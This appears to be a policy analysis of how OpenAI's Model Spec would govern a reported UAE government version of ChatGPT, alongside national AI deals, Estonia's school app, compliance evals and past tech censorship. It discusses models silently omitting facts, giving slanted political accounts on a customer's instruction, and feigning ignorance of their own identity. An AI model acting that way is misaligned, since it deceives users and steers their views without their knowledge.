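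Objectivity is normally a default that a developer or user can switch off. Under that last commitment, however, a localized version of global ChatGPT has to keep it, because the user level is above the guideline level. An individual in Dubai can still ask for a one-sided essay, but OpenAI should not make one-sided answers the standard for everyone in the country.

In its localization statement, OpenAI says that localization may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". The word "balance" means the rule covers silent omissions as well as false statements.

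The consumer red lines do less to protect a model's willingness to discuss a subject. The rule against avoiding controversial topics is only a guideline, so on a literal reading localization could override it. OpenAI illustrates the rule with a question about Tiananmen Square. It rejects a reply that declines to discuss the subject and one that praises the square's cultural significance without mentioning the 1989 massacre. If localization caused the reply praising the square, it would still break the consumer red lines, because it changes the substance of the answer. A refusal might not break them, although OpenAI promises to be open about significant changes in behaviour, and elsewhere in the Spec it counts refusing controversial topics as a way of steering people.

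### Why the government version probably falls outside

The Spec encourages organisations to follow the consumer red lines but does not require it, whether they build on OpenAI's models or administer a ChatGPT subscription. The government version, as Semafor described it, would be an organisation's product under either arrangement.

OpenAI's consumer red lines cover direct-to-consumer products "including ChatGPT". OpenAI evidently doesn't mean everything sold under that name, because straight after listing the red lines it treats organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions separately. The name alone therefore doesn't settle whether the red lines apply to the UAE's version.

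A chatbot on a ministry's public website would be a less clear case. Its users would be ordinary residents, but the consumer red lines would probably not apply because the ministry would be offering the service. They would clearly apply only if OpenAI offered the chatbot to residents itself. Residents have the most to lose if a chatbot follows a political line, yet they could be using one without the strongest protections against that.

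In its localization statement, OpenAI says that the Spec's rules apply everywhere it deploys its models, and that it makes additional consumer promises for products it provides directly. Both claims are accurate, but OpenAI leaves out the Spec's sentence that organisations do not have to follow the additional promises. A reader who had just seen Semafor's story could reasonably think that the promise about facts covered the government version.

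OpenAI could still write that promise into its contract with G42 or the government. It has not published any such contract.

### What the law can remove

The legal exception in the consumer red lines could be broad. Emirati media standards require respect for the system of government and for state policies, so a cautious lawyer could justify removing a lot of political content. The main safeguard is disclosure. In each affected response, the model has to say what type of information it removed and why. It also has to identify anything it added for legal reasons, such as an official statement about a trial.

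This disclosure rule may apply more widely than OpenAI's other promises about localization. It appears in the Spec's section on complying with local law, and its wording doesn't limit it to consumer products. It has system-level authority, so OpenAI could switch it off, but G42 or a ministry could not. However, the localization statement lists the same promise among those for consumer products, so OpenAI may not intend it to apply elsewhere.

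Even if the rule does apply to the government version, it covers only content that the law requires OpenAI to remove. The model could therefore follow a political line that the government merely prefers, at an official's request, without disclosing it. This is odd, since the model would have to disclose a restriction that a court could enforce.

A notice also has to be specific to be useful. "Political information removed under UAE law" and "the outcome of a 2013 trial removed under the cybercrime law" both identify a type of information and a reason, but a reader would know what to look for only from the second. Neither the Spec's section on the law nor the localization statement includes a sample notice.

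The law could also conflict with safety. Suppose the authorities deny that an explosion has happened, and a resident who heard one asks global ChatGPT what to do. ChatGPT might have a legal reason not to contradict the authorities, but under the Spec, models must keep providing safety-critical information where the red lines require it. ChatGPT could still tell her to stay away from the windows and explain how to reach the emergency services.

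### The four kinds of altered answer

The table shows how the October 2025 rules apply to the four ways a model can withhold or distort political information, assuming that a ministry or G42 acts as the developer of the government version.

| Kind of answer | Global ChatGPT | Government version |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a legal reason | Allowed if the law requires it | Allowed if the law requires it; otherwise the reason is false, and the model should not give it unless instructed |
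| Unexplained refusal | Barred if the law is the reason; otherwise weakly protected | Allowed if the customer asks for it; barred if the law is the reason |
| Silent omission | Barred | Allowed if the customer asks for it, unless it amounts to manipulation; barred if the law is the reason |
| Slanted account | Barred | Allowed if the customer asks for it, unless it amounts to manipulation |

Whether the law requires a refusal matters most, because that determines whether the user should get an explanation. The version of ChatGPT matters more when the answer is slanted. The same one-sided history of the mass trials would break OpenAI's promise in global ChatGPT but could be an ordinary customization in the government version.

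The method also affects which rules apply. According to OpenAI, truthfulness and objectivity should change only through explicit instructions, so that the shift stays "transparent and legible". A written instruction from the ministry meets that standard in form, although only people with access to the instruction can read it. If engineers instead fine-tuned the political line into the model, it would depart from the Spec's defaults without any instruction in the conversation, which fits OpenAI's explanation less well. OpenAI could reply that the customer had explicitly requested the change in a contract.

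Most of the Spec's detailed rules would not apply to a filter around the model, because the Spec describes the model and not the whole product. If G42 ran a keyword filter that blocked certain answers, the model could follow every rule while users saw refusals in place of those answers. The universal red lines would still limit what OpenAI allowed its customer to do.

### Is a political line manipulation?

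There is a serious argument that OpenAI's rules bar a chatbot from following a political line anywhere, whoever runs it. The universal red lines forbid manipulation and undermining human autonomy. OpenAI calls forming opinions a core part of that autonomy, and says a model can steer people by concealing relevant facts or leaving out viewpoints. If hiding one side of a political question undermines autonomy, the rules also forbid it in the government version.

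Two root rules add some support. One bars models from censoring topics in a way that, "if repeated at scale", could shut viewpoints out of public life. A chatbot used across a whole government could have that effect. The other forbids helping to manipulate the political views of particular groups, and one of its examples is a request to turn Indian voters against their government. If those voters count as a targeted group because of their nationality, a system designed to keep Emiratis loyal might also be targeting a group.

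But each of these passages has a limit. The one on steering covers a model that pursues its own agenda, not one that carries out a ministry's agenda on instruction. The rule on censoring topics lets the model refuse whenever the chain of command requires it, and that chain includes developers. The rule on targeted groups allows political persuasion aimed at a broad audience, such as a speech in favour of a candidate.

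The affirmative-action example is also hard to reconcile with a total ban. So is one in which a developer tells a chatbot to deflect questions about which model it uses, and OpenAI approves when the chatbot claims not to know. OpenAI evidently accepts some one-sidedness, and even some deception, when a customer asks for it.

The structure of the red lines also suggests that some political slants are permissible outside consumer products. If every political slant counted as manipulation, the universal red lines would already forbid it, and OpenAI would hardly need a separate promise of objectivity for consumers.

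A chatbot that gives officials the government's position when they ask about policy is therefore probably within the rules. A public chatbot that hid the mass trials from everyone who asked about them would be much harder to defend. One that gave residents false information about how to vote for the Federal National Council would clearly erode civic participation. Cases in between depend on how OpenAI interprets "manipulation", which the red lines do not define.

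The published examples give OpenAI limited help with such cases. A company whose chatbot argues against affirmative action is one voice among many in its country, unlike a government that imprisons people for arguing the other side, even if their instructions to the model look the same. Mowshowitz makes the related criticism that many of the new examples in the October 2026 edition have answers too obvious to teach a model or a reader how to handle difficult cases.

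### The usage policies

OpenAI also has usage policies, which govern what customers do with its models. According to the October 2025 Spec, they prohibit political campaigning and lobbying, including "the generation of political messaging at scale". They also prohibit some forms of intentional deception.

These policies would clearly prohibit some uses of the government version. An official who used it to write thousands of social media posts praising the rulers before an election would be producing political messages at scale. If the chatbot gave a colleague a biased answer, that would less clearly be campaigning, particularly in a country with no parties and unelected rulers. The ban on deception might fit that case better, especially if the ministry told its staff that the chatbot was neutral.

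The policies would also be hard to enforce. When a developer breaks them, OpenAI can act against the developer's account. Here it would have to act against a government for using a product that OpenAI had helped design, while seeking investment from funds linked to the same state. It is more realistic to expect OpenAI to refuse to build an improper feature than to punish the customer afterwards.

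### Why OpenAI gives organisations this freedom

Many organisations have good reasons to restrict a chatbot. In the Spec's examples, a recipe app declines to discuss sport and a tutor withholds the solution so the student can work it out. A ministry could reasonably want a tool that explains its policy without debating it. Requiring every product to give balanced answers would rule out many of these uses.

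OpenAI also says it doesn't want to judge its customers' purposes too closely. It argues that if its models followed only the instructions that served its own view of the public good, it would be deciding what is moral for a very large number of people. This is a fair concern about an American company with customers all over the world. But OpenAI already makes such judgements when it bans persecution and manipulation, so the argument doesn't explain why customers should decide which political content to leave out.

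Two of OpenAI's other reasons are weaker when the customer is a government. OpenAI trusts that developers who restrict their users too much will lose them to competitors in an open market. But a civil servant uses the chatbot her employer provides, and the employer may have wanted the restriction. OpenAI also says that people can always turn to its consumer products for a transparent experience, but that helps only officials who already doubt the government chatbot's answer.

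The October 2026 edition may strengthen the case against a hidden political line. Newsroom America reports that the edition's value of human agency means strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves". An official who unknowingly receives only one side of an argument is less able to do any of these. However, OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach, and it still lets developers direct their applications within boundaries it sets. When the ministry and the official want different things, both can appeal to faithfulness to human intent, and the ministry ranks higher.

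### How well do models follow the rules?

Even where the rules are clear, OpenAI's models do not always follow them. OpenAI calls the Spec a target, and usually writes it to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of what its models do. In March 2026 it published *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), which tested how closely six OpenAI models follow the Spec, using 596 short prompts that cover 225 points in it. GPT-5 Thinking graded each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a response passed if its median score was 6 or 7.

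| Model | Responses that followed the Spec |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

GPT-5.4 Thinking therefore failed on roughly 77 of the 596 prompts. The test gives every prompt equal weight, however rare or important the situation, so this doesn't mean that the model breaks the rules in 13 percent of ordinary conversations. The prompts were also simple, everyday ones, so users who try to trick a model, or ask about subjects on which its instructions conflict, might see more failures. An OpenAI model marked the answers of other OpenAI models, and in one case its own, although human reviewers had checked the prompts and marking guides.

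The test is too coarse to detect a political line. It has fewer than three prompts for each point in the Spec, so it might include only a handful on objectivity, and a model could pass those while giving slanted answers about one country. A high score also wouldn't rule out slant in the government version, because following a customer's one-sided instruction counts as compliance. Testing the promise about facts would require separate questions on Emirati politics, graded for balance regardless of the customer's instructions.

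## Is the UAE version a template for other countries?

By December 2026 OpenAI had agreements in at least 18 countries, but the only localized version of ChatGPT it had named was a learning app for Estonian schools. Most of the other deals are for standard models, computing power or training. The UAE's government version would be the first known case of OpenAI adapting ChatGPT to a government's political outlook.

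### What OpenAI offers governments

When OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Countries, it aimed for ten projects in the first phase. It offered governments data centres in their own countries and a ChatGPT for their citizens, customized to the local language and culture. In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate and contribute local money, alongside OpenAI's, to a national fund for startups.

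Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* noted that the American government can influence where similar projects happen through its export controls. In *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities*, Schwartz (2025) questioned whether countries could afford the computing power and engineers.

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) listed 11 partner countries in January, one more than the original target. An education programme launched that month added four more, and Singapore, Malta and Chile followed. The table groups the 18 countries by the main thing each gets, although several deals cover more than one.

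| Main element of the deal | Countries | Change to how ChatGPT behaves |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Argentina, Australia, Norway, South Korea, UAE, United Kingdom | None announced; Semafor reported one for the UAE |
| Tools for schools and universities | Estonia, Greece, Italy, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago | A learning app in Estonia; possibly a teaching assistant in Jordan |
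| AI for civil servants | Chile, Germany | None announced |
| Subscriptions for the public | Malta | None announced |
| Training for small businesses and founders | Ireland | None announced |

Malta's deal comes closest to the original offer of ChatGPT for citizens. According to OpenAI (2026), people who complete a course developed by the University of Malta get a free year of ChatGPT Plus, the paid consumer version. But they get the same product as subscribers elsewhere. In Germany, OpenAI plans to supply government agencies through a cloud service run by the software company SAP. This changes where the model runs and who oversees it, but not the content of its answers.

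Chile's agreement with OpenAI, signed in November 2026, is a non-binding memorandum with no promise to invest or buy anything (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*). The science ministry will explore using AI in its paperwork and training its staff.

Jordan is harder to classify. OpenAI (2026) says more than a million students there have used an AI education assistant called Siraj, which is older than Inception42's Arabic model of the same name. Jordanian developers could have built the assistant on a standard model by adding their own instructions and documents, and OpenAI has not said whether it adapted the underlying model.

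The UAE is also part of the education programme. In secondary schools, the programme starts with small pilots designed around the local curriculum (OpenAI, 2026), so the first version of ChatGPT that OpenAI openly localizes for the UAE could be for pupils rather than officials.

### The Estonian schools pilot

Estonia's app is part of AI Leap, a national programme launched in 2025 to bring AI into upper secondary schools. Between 64 and 90 percent of students were already using commercial AI tools for schoolwork, according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, and educators worried that ready-made answers would stop students from learning to think for themselves.

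OpenAI built the Estonian app with researchers at the University of Tartu. When a student asks for an essay about Greek gods, the usual ChatGPT writes one, while the Estonian app first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time. It gives short answers and can direct students to Estonian support services if a conversation contains warning signs about their welfare.

Estonian educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for the app's behaviour, such as whether it helps a student plan, prompts them to find their own mistakes and asks them to explain their reasoning. The developers continuously test the app against these criteria and adjust it when it falls short. The Estonian Language Institute helps improve the language and cultural accuracy of the models AI Leap uses, according to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*.

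Neither OpenAI nor AI Leap has said how much of this behaviour comes from fine-tuning and how much from a system message. A good system message could probably produce most of it, so even the one localized version OpenAI has named may run on the same model as everyone else's ChatGPT.

The app replies only in Estonian, except in language lessons. This protects a language with about a million speakers, but it is also a political choice. Estonia has a large Russian-speaking minority and has been moving its Russian-language schools to teaching in Estonian since 2024, so the language rule is an example of how a localized chatbot can carry out government policy without censoring anything.

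Estonian officials wanted a European option and held talks with the French company Mistral, but its product was not ready, according to The Innovator's *Estonia's AI Leap*. Their agreements with OpenAI and Google forbid the companies to train models on student data. Parliament had to change the law in December 2025 before schools could use AI applications in formal teaching.

Students in Estonia got access in late January 2026. By March, 7,700 of the roughly 20,000 eligible students had activated accounts, and just under half of those used the app each week. In May, OpenAI said that ChatGPT Edu "now reaches over 20,000 students" in Estonia. That figure is close to the number of eligible students, so it probably counts all students with access, not just those who use the app.

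Uptake also varied a lot between schools. *Tehisaru* (2026), an article in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht, draws on interviews with 22 students and 11 teachers at five schools between February and April. At some schools, people didn't know how to create an account or change a password.

Early opinions of the app are mixed. About 900 students tried it in late 2025, and Apolitical reports that they liked being asked questions. An education ministry official told The Innovator that students at first did not like this approach "at all", because they were used to quick answers. *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of a November 2026 report by OpenAI, gives the app an average satisfaction score of 3.07 out of 5 from 182 respondents. Its net promoter score was −27.5, meaning the share of people unlikely to recommend it was 27.5 percentage points higher than the share of enthusiasts.

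A tutor that makes students work harder may be less popular and still teach them more. The University of Tartu is testing this in a randomised trial with Stanford University and OpenAI, but OpenAI's November report contained no results on learning. To its credit, OpenAI wrote that satisfaction and the number of accounts are not evidence of learning, and advised governments to commission evaluations that a supplier cannot block.

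AI Leap also commissioned a risk assessment from the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics. AI Leap's summary lists 12 risks, including rising prices, a poor fit with Estonian culture, and "value drift", in which an app controlled by a foreign supplier passes on values that conflict with those of the Estonian state. A home-built app could be lower in quality and less secure, according to the assessment.

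| | Estonian learning app | UAE government version, as Semafor described it |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Students in grades 10 and 11 | The government; the number is not public |
| Language | Estonian, except in language lessons | Emirati Arabic expected |
| Changes to content | Questions before answers, short replies, local support services | Political outlook and speech limits reported as aims |
| Who sets them | Estonian psychologists and researchers, with OpenAI | Not public; OpenAI and G42 are building it |
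| Openness | Announced, with a published risk assessment and a trial under way | No announcement, criteria or evaluation |

Both projects start from a government's belief that the standard ChatGPT does not suit its country. Their differences in openness matter more than those in language. An Estonian parent can find out roughly what the app is supposed to do and who decided that, while an Emirati official would have to rely on a news story.

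### Microsoft in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia

Governments can also use AI that runs inside their borders without a special version from OpenAI. The Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement (2026) said when it announced its 35,000 Microsoft 365 Copilot licences in July that all AI processing would take place inside the UAE, a broader promise than OpenAI makes for ChatGPT.

Copilot has relied heavily on OpenAI's models since its launch in 2023, so many Abu Dhabi officials may already be using those models every day. The department described local processing, training and security controls, but no changes to the model's politics or dialect. It also said foreign governments were interested in the arrangement. The arrangement is probably an easier template to copy than a custom ChatGPT, because another government could buy much the same package.

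Saudi Arabia has put more emphasis on owning its chatbot. Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, released Humain Chat in August 2025. The chatbot runs on a version of ALLaM, and Humain promoted its Arabic and its knowledge of Islamic culture and values. Saudi Arabia can set the chatbot's political limits without negotiating with a foreign supplier, as the UAE can with its own models.

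But Humain also offers American models. In August 2025 it began offering OpenAI's open-weight models from data centres in Saudi Arabia, and that November it agreed to deploy xAI's Grok across the country. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) says the company was adding the open-weight models to OpenAI for Countries. A government that downloads one can fine-tune it to follow a political line, and OpenAI would have few practical ways to prevent this.

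### How Google, Apple and Facebook handled censorship

American technology companies faced similar demands long before chatbots, and three well-documented cases ended differently.

Google opened a censored Chinese search engine in 2006. When it removed results for legal reasons, it put a notice on the page, much as OpenAI now promises to do for global ChatGPT. In January 2010 Google announced that hackers in China had attacked it and targeted the email accounts of human rights activists. It also said it would no longer censor results. It redirected Chinese users to its Hong Kong site that March, and China later blocked the service. Google worked on another censored search engine for China, called Dragonfly, but told the US Senate in 2019 that it had ended the project.

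In 2017 Apple removed VPN apps from its Chinese app store because they lacked government licences. It told two American senators that it had removed 674 that year. Apple argued that it had to follow the law where it did business, and it kept one of its largest markets. Chinese users could still buy its phones but lost an easy way to reach the uncensored internet.

Facebook at first resisted the Vietnamese government's demands to restrict posts. In early 2020, state-owned telecoms companies took its local servers offline for about seven weeks, which made the service very slow. Facebook then agreed to restrict many more posts that the government considered illegal, according to Reuters. By November the government was threatening to shut Facebook down unless it removed still more.

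The Vietnamese case is the most relevant to the UAE, because local servers gave the government leverage. OpenAI could find it harder to refuse a government demand once it depends on Stargate UAE for computing power and many of its customers there require local processing. A company can leave, as Google did, but Google gave up a market where it had strong local competition. If OpenAI left the UAE, it would risk losing a data-centre site and possibly future investment, as well as the market.

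Social media companies could also hide a post in one country and leave it visible elsewhere, so foreign readers could see exactly what was missing. This option suits chatbots less well because they write each answer anew. If a government version omits a fact, there is no original answer to compare it with.

### Is this "democratic AI"?

OpenAI presented OpenAI for Countries as a way to spread "democratic AI", giving as examples people's freedom to choose how they use AI, a free market, and "the prevention of government use of AI to amass control". The UAE, the first partner, is a federation of monarchies where political parties are illegal. In its January 2026 report, OpenAI nevertheless describes Stargate UAE as the anchor of the region's "democratic AI rails".

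A chatbot with a political line would fit the first and third examples badly. Civil servants would not choose the line and might not know about it, and the government would gain another way to influence what its staff read. A tool that only drafted letters in Emirati Arabic would raise neither problem, so the dispute depends mostly on whether OpenAI agrees to the political part of the request.

"Democratic" may describe the supplier more than the customer. OpenAI's May 2025 statement of its approach to security for the programme included the principle of building an international coalition for "U.S.-built democratic AI". On that reading, a country takes part by choosing American technology over Chinese, whatever its own political system. The partners in Kazakhstan and Jordan fit this meaning of "democratic" better than the usual one.

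OpenAI has three main arguments for working with such governments. The simplest is that residents of the UAE benefit from a good tutor, translator or medical reference as much as anyone else, and it would be unfair to deny them one because they cannot vote their rulers out. This is a strong argument for offering ChatGPT in the UAE, but it does little to justify giving it a political line, since more than 3.5 million residents already used it without one by January 2026.

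OpenAI also appeals to local choice, promising AI "of, by, and for the needs of each particular country". The argument has some force because an American company has no obvious right to decide how a school in Tallinn or a ministry in Abu Dhabi should use AI. But it is stronger where citizens can influence the choice. Estonia's voters can replace the ministers behind AI Leap, while the UAE's government chooses on everyone's behalf, and someone who publicly objects to its political system could go to prison.

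The most serious argument for agreeing to such requests concerns China. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told Axios that the world would have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI. If OpenAI refuses a government, that government may buy a Chinese model whose developers must already follow political rules. OpenAI would then have no influence over how the model is used, and its ban on uses such as persecution and mass surveillance would not apply.

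This argument is weaker for the UAE than for many other countries. The UAE has agreed to cut AI ties with China and has capable models of its own, so without OpenAI it would probably use an Emirati model or another American one. The benefit of choosing OpenAI also shrinks with each political concession the company makes. If the government version avoided the same subjects as a local model built to follow the government's restrictions, officials would get better help with drafting and coding but no wider range of political views.

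OpenAI has since acknowledged, in its principles for national security partnerships, that some important American partners "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". It says that strategic alignment alone should not decide such cases, and that it will also consider human rights, oversight and the project's risks. It may narrow or end a partnership if a partner's conduct keeps conflicting with the principles.

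These principles cover national security and law enforcement, so they would not normally apply to a chatbot for drafting ministry documents. One of their protections would also be weak in the UAE. OpenAI will not support using AI to retaliate against people for the "lawful exercise of rights", but Emirati law criminalizes a good deal of political criticism. The protection would be much stronger if OpenAI judged lawfulness by international human rights standards, but the document does not specify whether it does.

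### Democracies set political terms too

In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order that tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The models should not favour dogmas such as diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

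The order is a political intervention in what a government's chatbots say, and its examples are one-sided. An AI company that wants federal business has a reason to make its models more cautious about racism or gender, even if its lawyers think the text requires only neutrality. The company might then make the same change for everyone, because maintaining a separate federal model costs more.

But unlike a hidden political line, the order is public, so courts, journalists and opposition politicians can challenge it, and many have criticised it. It also lets suppliers comply with its rule on ideological judgements partly by disclosing documents such as the system message. Nothing known about the UAE project rules out secret instructions to favour the country's rulers, whereas the order as written would forbid a model with such instructions to favour the president.

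The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The order was presumably still in force in September 2026, when OpenAI agreed to waive licence fees for federal agencies and halve their usage charges, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*. OpenAI extended the offer to state, local and tribal governments, which the order does not cover.

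The American case weakens the claim that only authoritarian governments want political terms. The UAE can also fairly cite it in reply to American critics, but the reply is incomplete because a civil servant in Washington can publicly mock the order without facing prison.

### What favours national versions

Jais 3 showed that adapting a model is cheap by AI standards. AI Leap's total budget for the pilot year was €4 million, or about €200 per eligible student. The budget also covered work with 4,900 teachers.

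Governments also want more than translation. OpenAI says they consistently tell it they want sovereign AI they can help build. Euronews (2025) reported that Estonia planned to extend AI Leap to vocational schools and another 38,000 students from September 2026. OpenAI has been choosing a second group of countries for its education programme.

Partner companies could do some of the work of adapting OpenAI's models for other countries. OpenAI has committed $150 million to a network of partners that help customers use its models, according to Middle East AI News. One of them, EMB Global in Abu Dhabi, also builds AI systems for governments that want control over data and models. Such a partner could add a country's documents, terminology and standing instructions to a standard model without OpenAI announcing a national version.

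### What limits them

A country's version tuned on one model has to be adapted and tested again for the next. OpenAI released at least five models in 2026, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6.1. Updating a separate version for each of the 18 partner countries every time would have taken at least 90 rounds of adaptation that year. OpenAI could skip some updates, but customers would then fall behind, as those with local processing in the UAE already have. System messages are easier to carry over than fine-tuning, although a new model may follow the same instructions differently.

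Countries will also make conflicting demands. Argentina and the United Kingdom are both partners, and both claim the Falkland Islands, which Argentina calls the Malvinas. OpenAI could use each country's preferred name, but its rules for consumer products would not let the Argentine ChatGPT present Argentine sovereignty as settled while the British one did the same for British sovereignty. OpenAI would have more room to satisfy both governments with versions made for officials, but the contradiction would be obvious if someone published the answers side by side.

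Such a comparison would damage OpenAI's reputation well beyond the two countries. Estonia's risk assessment already treats a foreign supplier's values as a danger. If the UAE got OpenAI to build a hidden political line into its chatbot, Estonian officials could reasonably ask what else OpenAI would change for a large customer or under pressure from Washington. A company that schools, hospitals and courts rely on for trustworthy answers has more to lose from such doubts than it could earn from one government's chatbot.

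These limits make a separate ChatGPT for every country unlikely. Versions for defined groups, such as students or civil servants, are much more likely to spread. They would use a shared model with local instructions, documents and tests. Other governments will probably copy the UAE's local processing and its plans for AI in public services before they copy any political tuning.

A political line could still spread without becoming an official OpenAI product. A ministry with ordinary access to OpenAI's models could write its own system message, or pay a local company to write one, and OpenAI's rules would often allow this. Outsiders would find these versions harder to count than national partnerships, because neither the ministry nor OpenAI would have to announce them.
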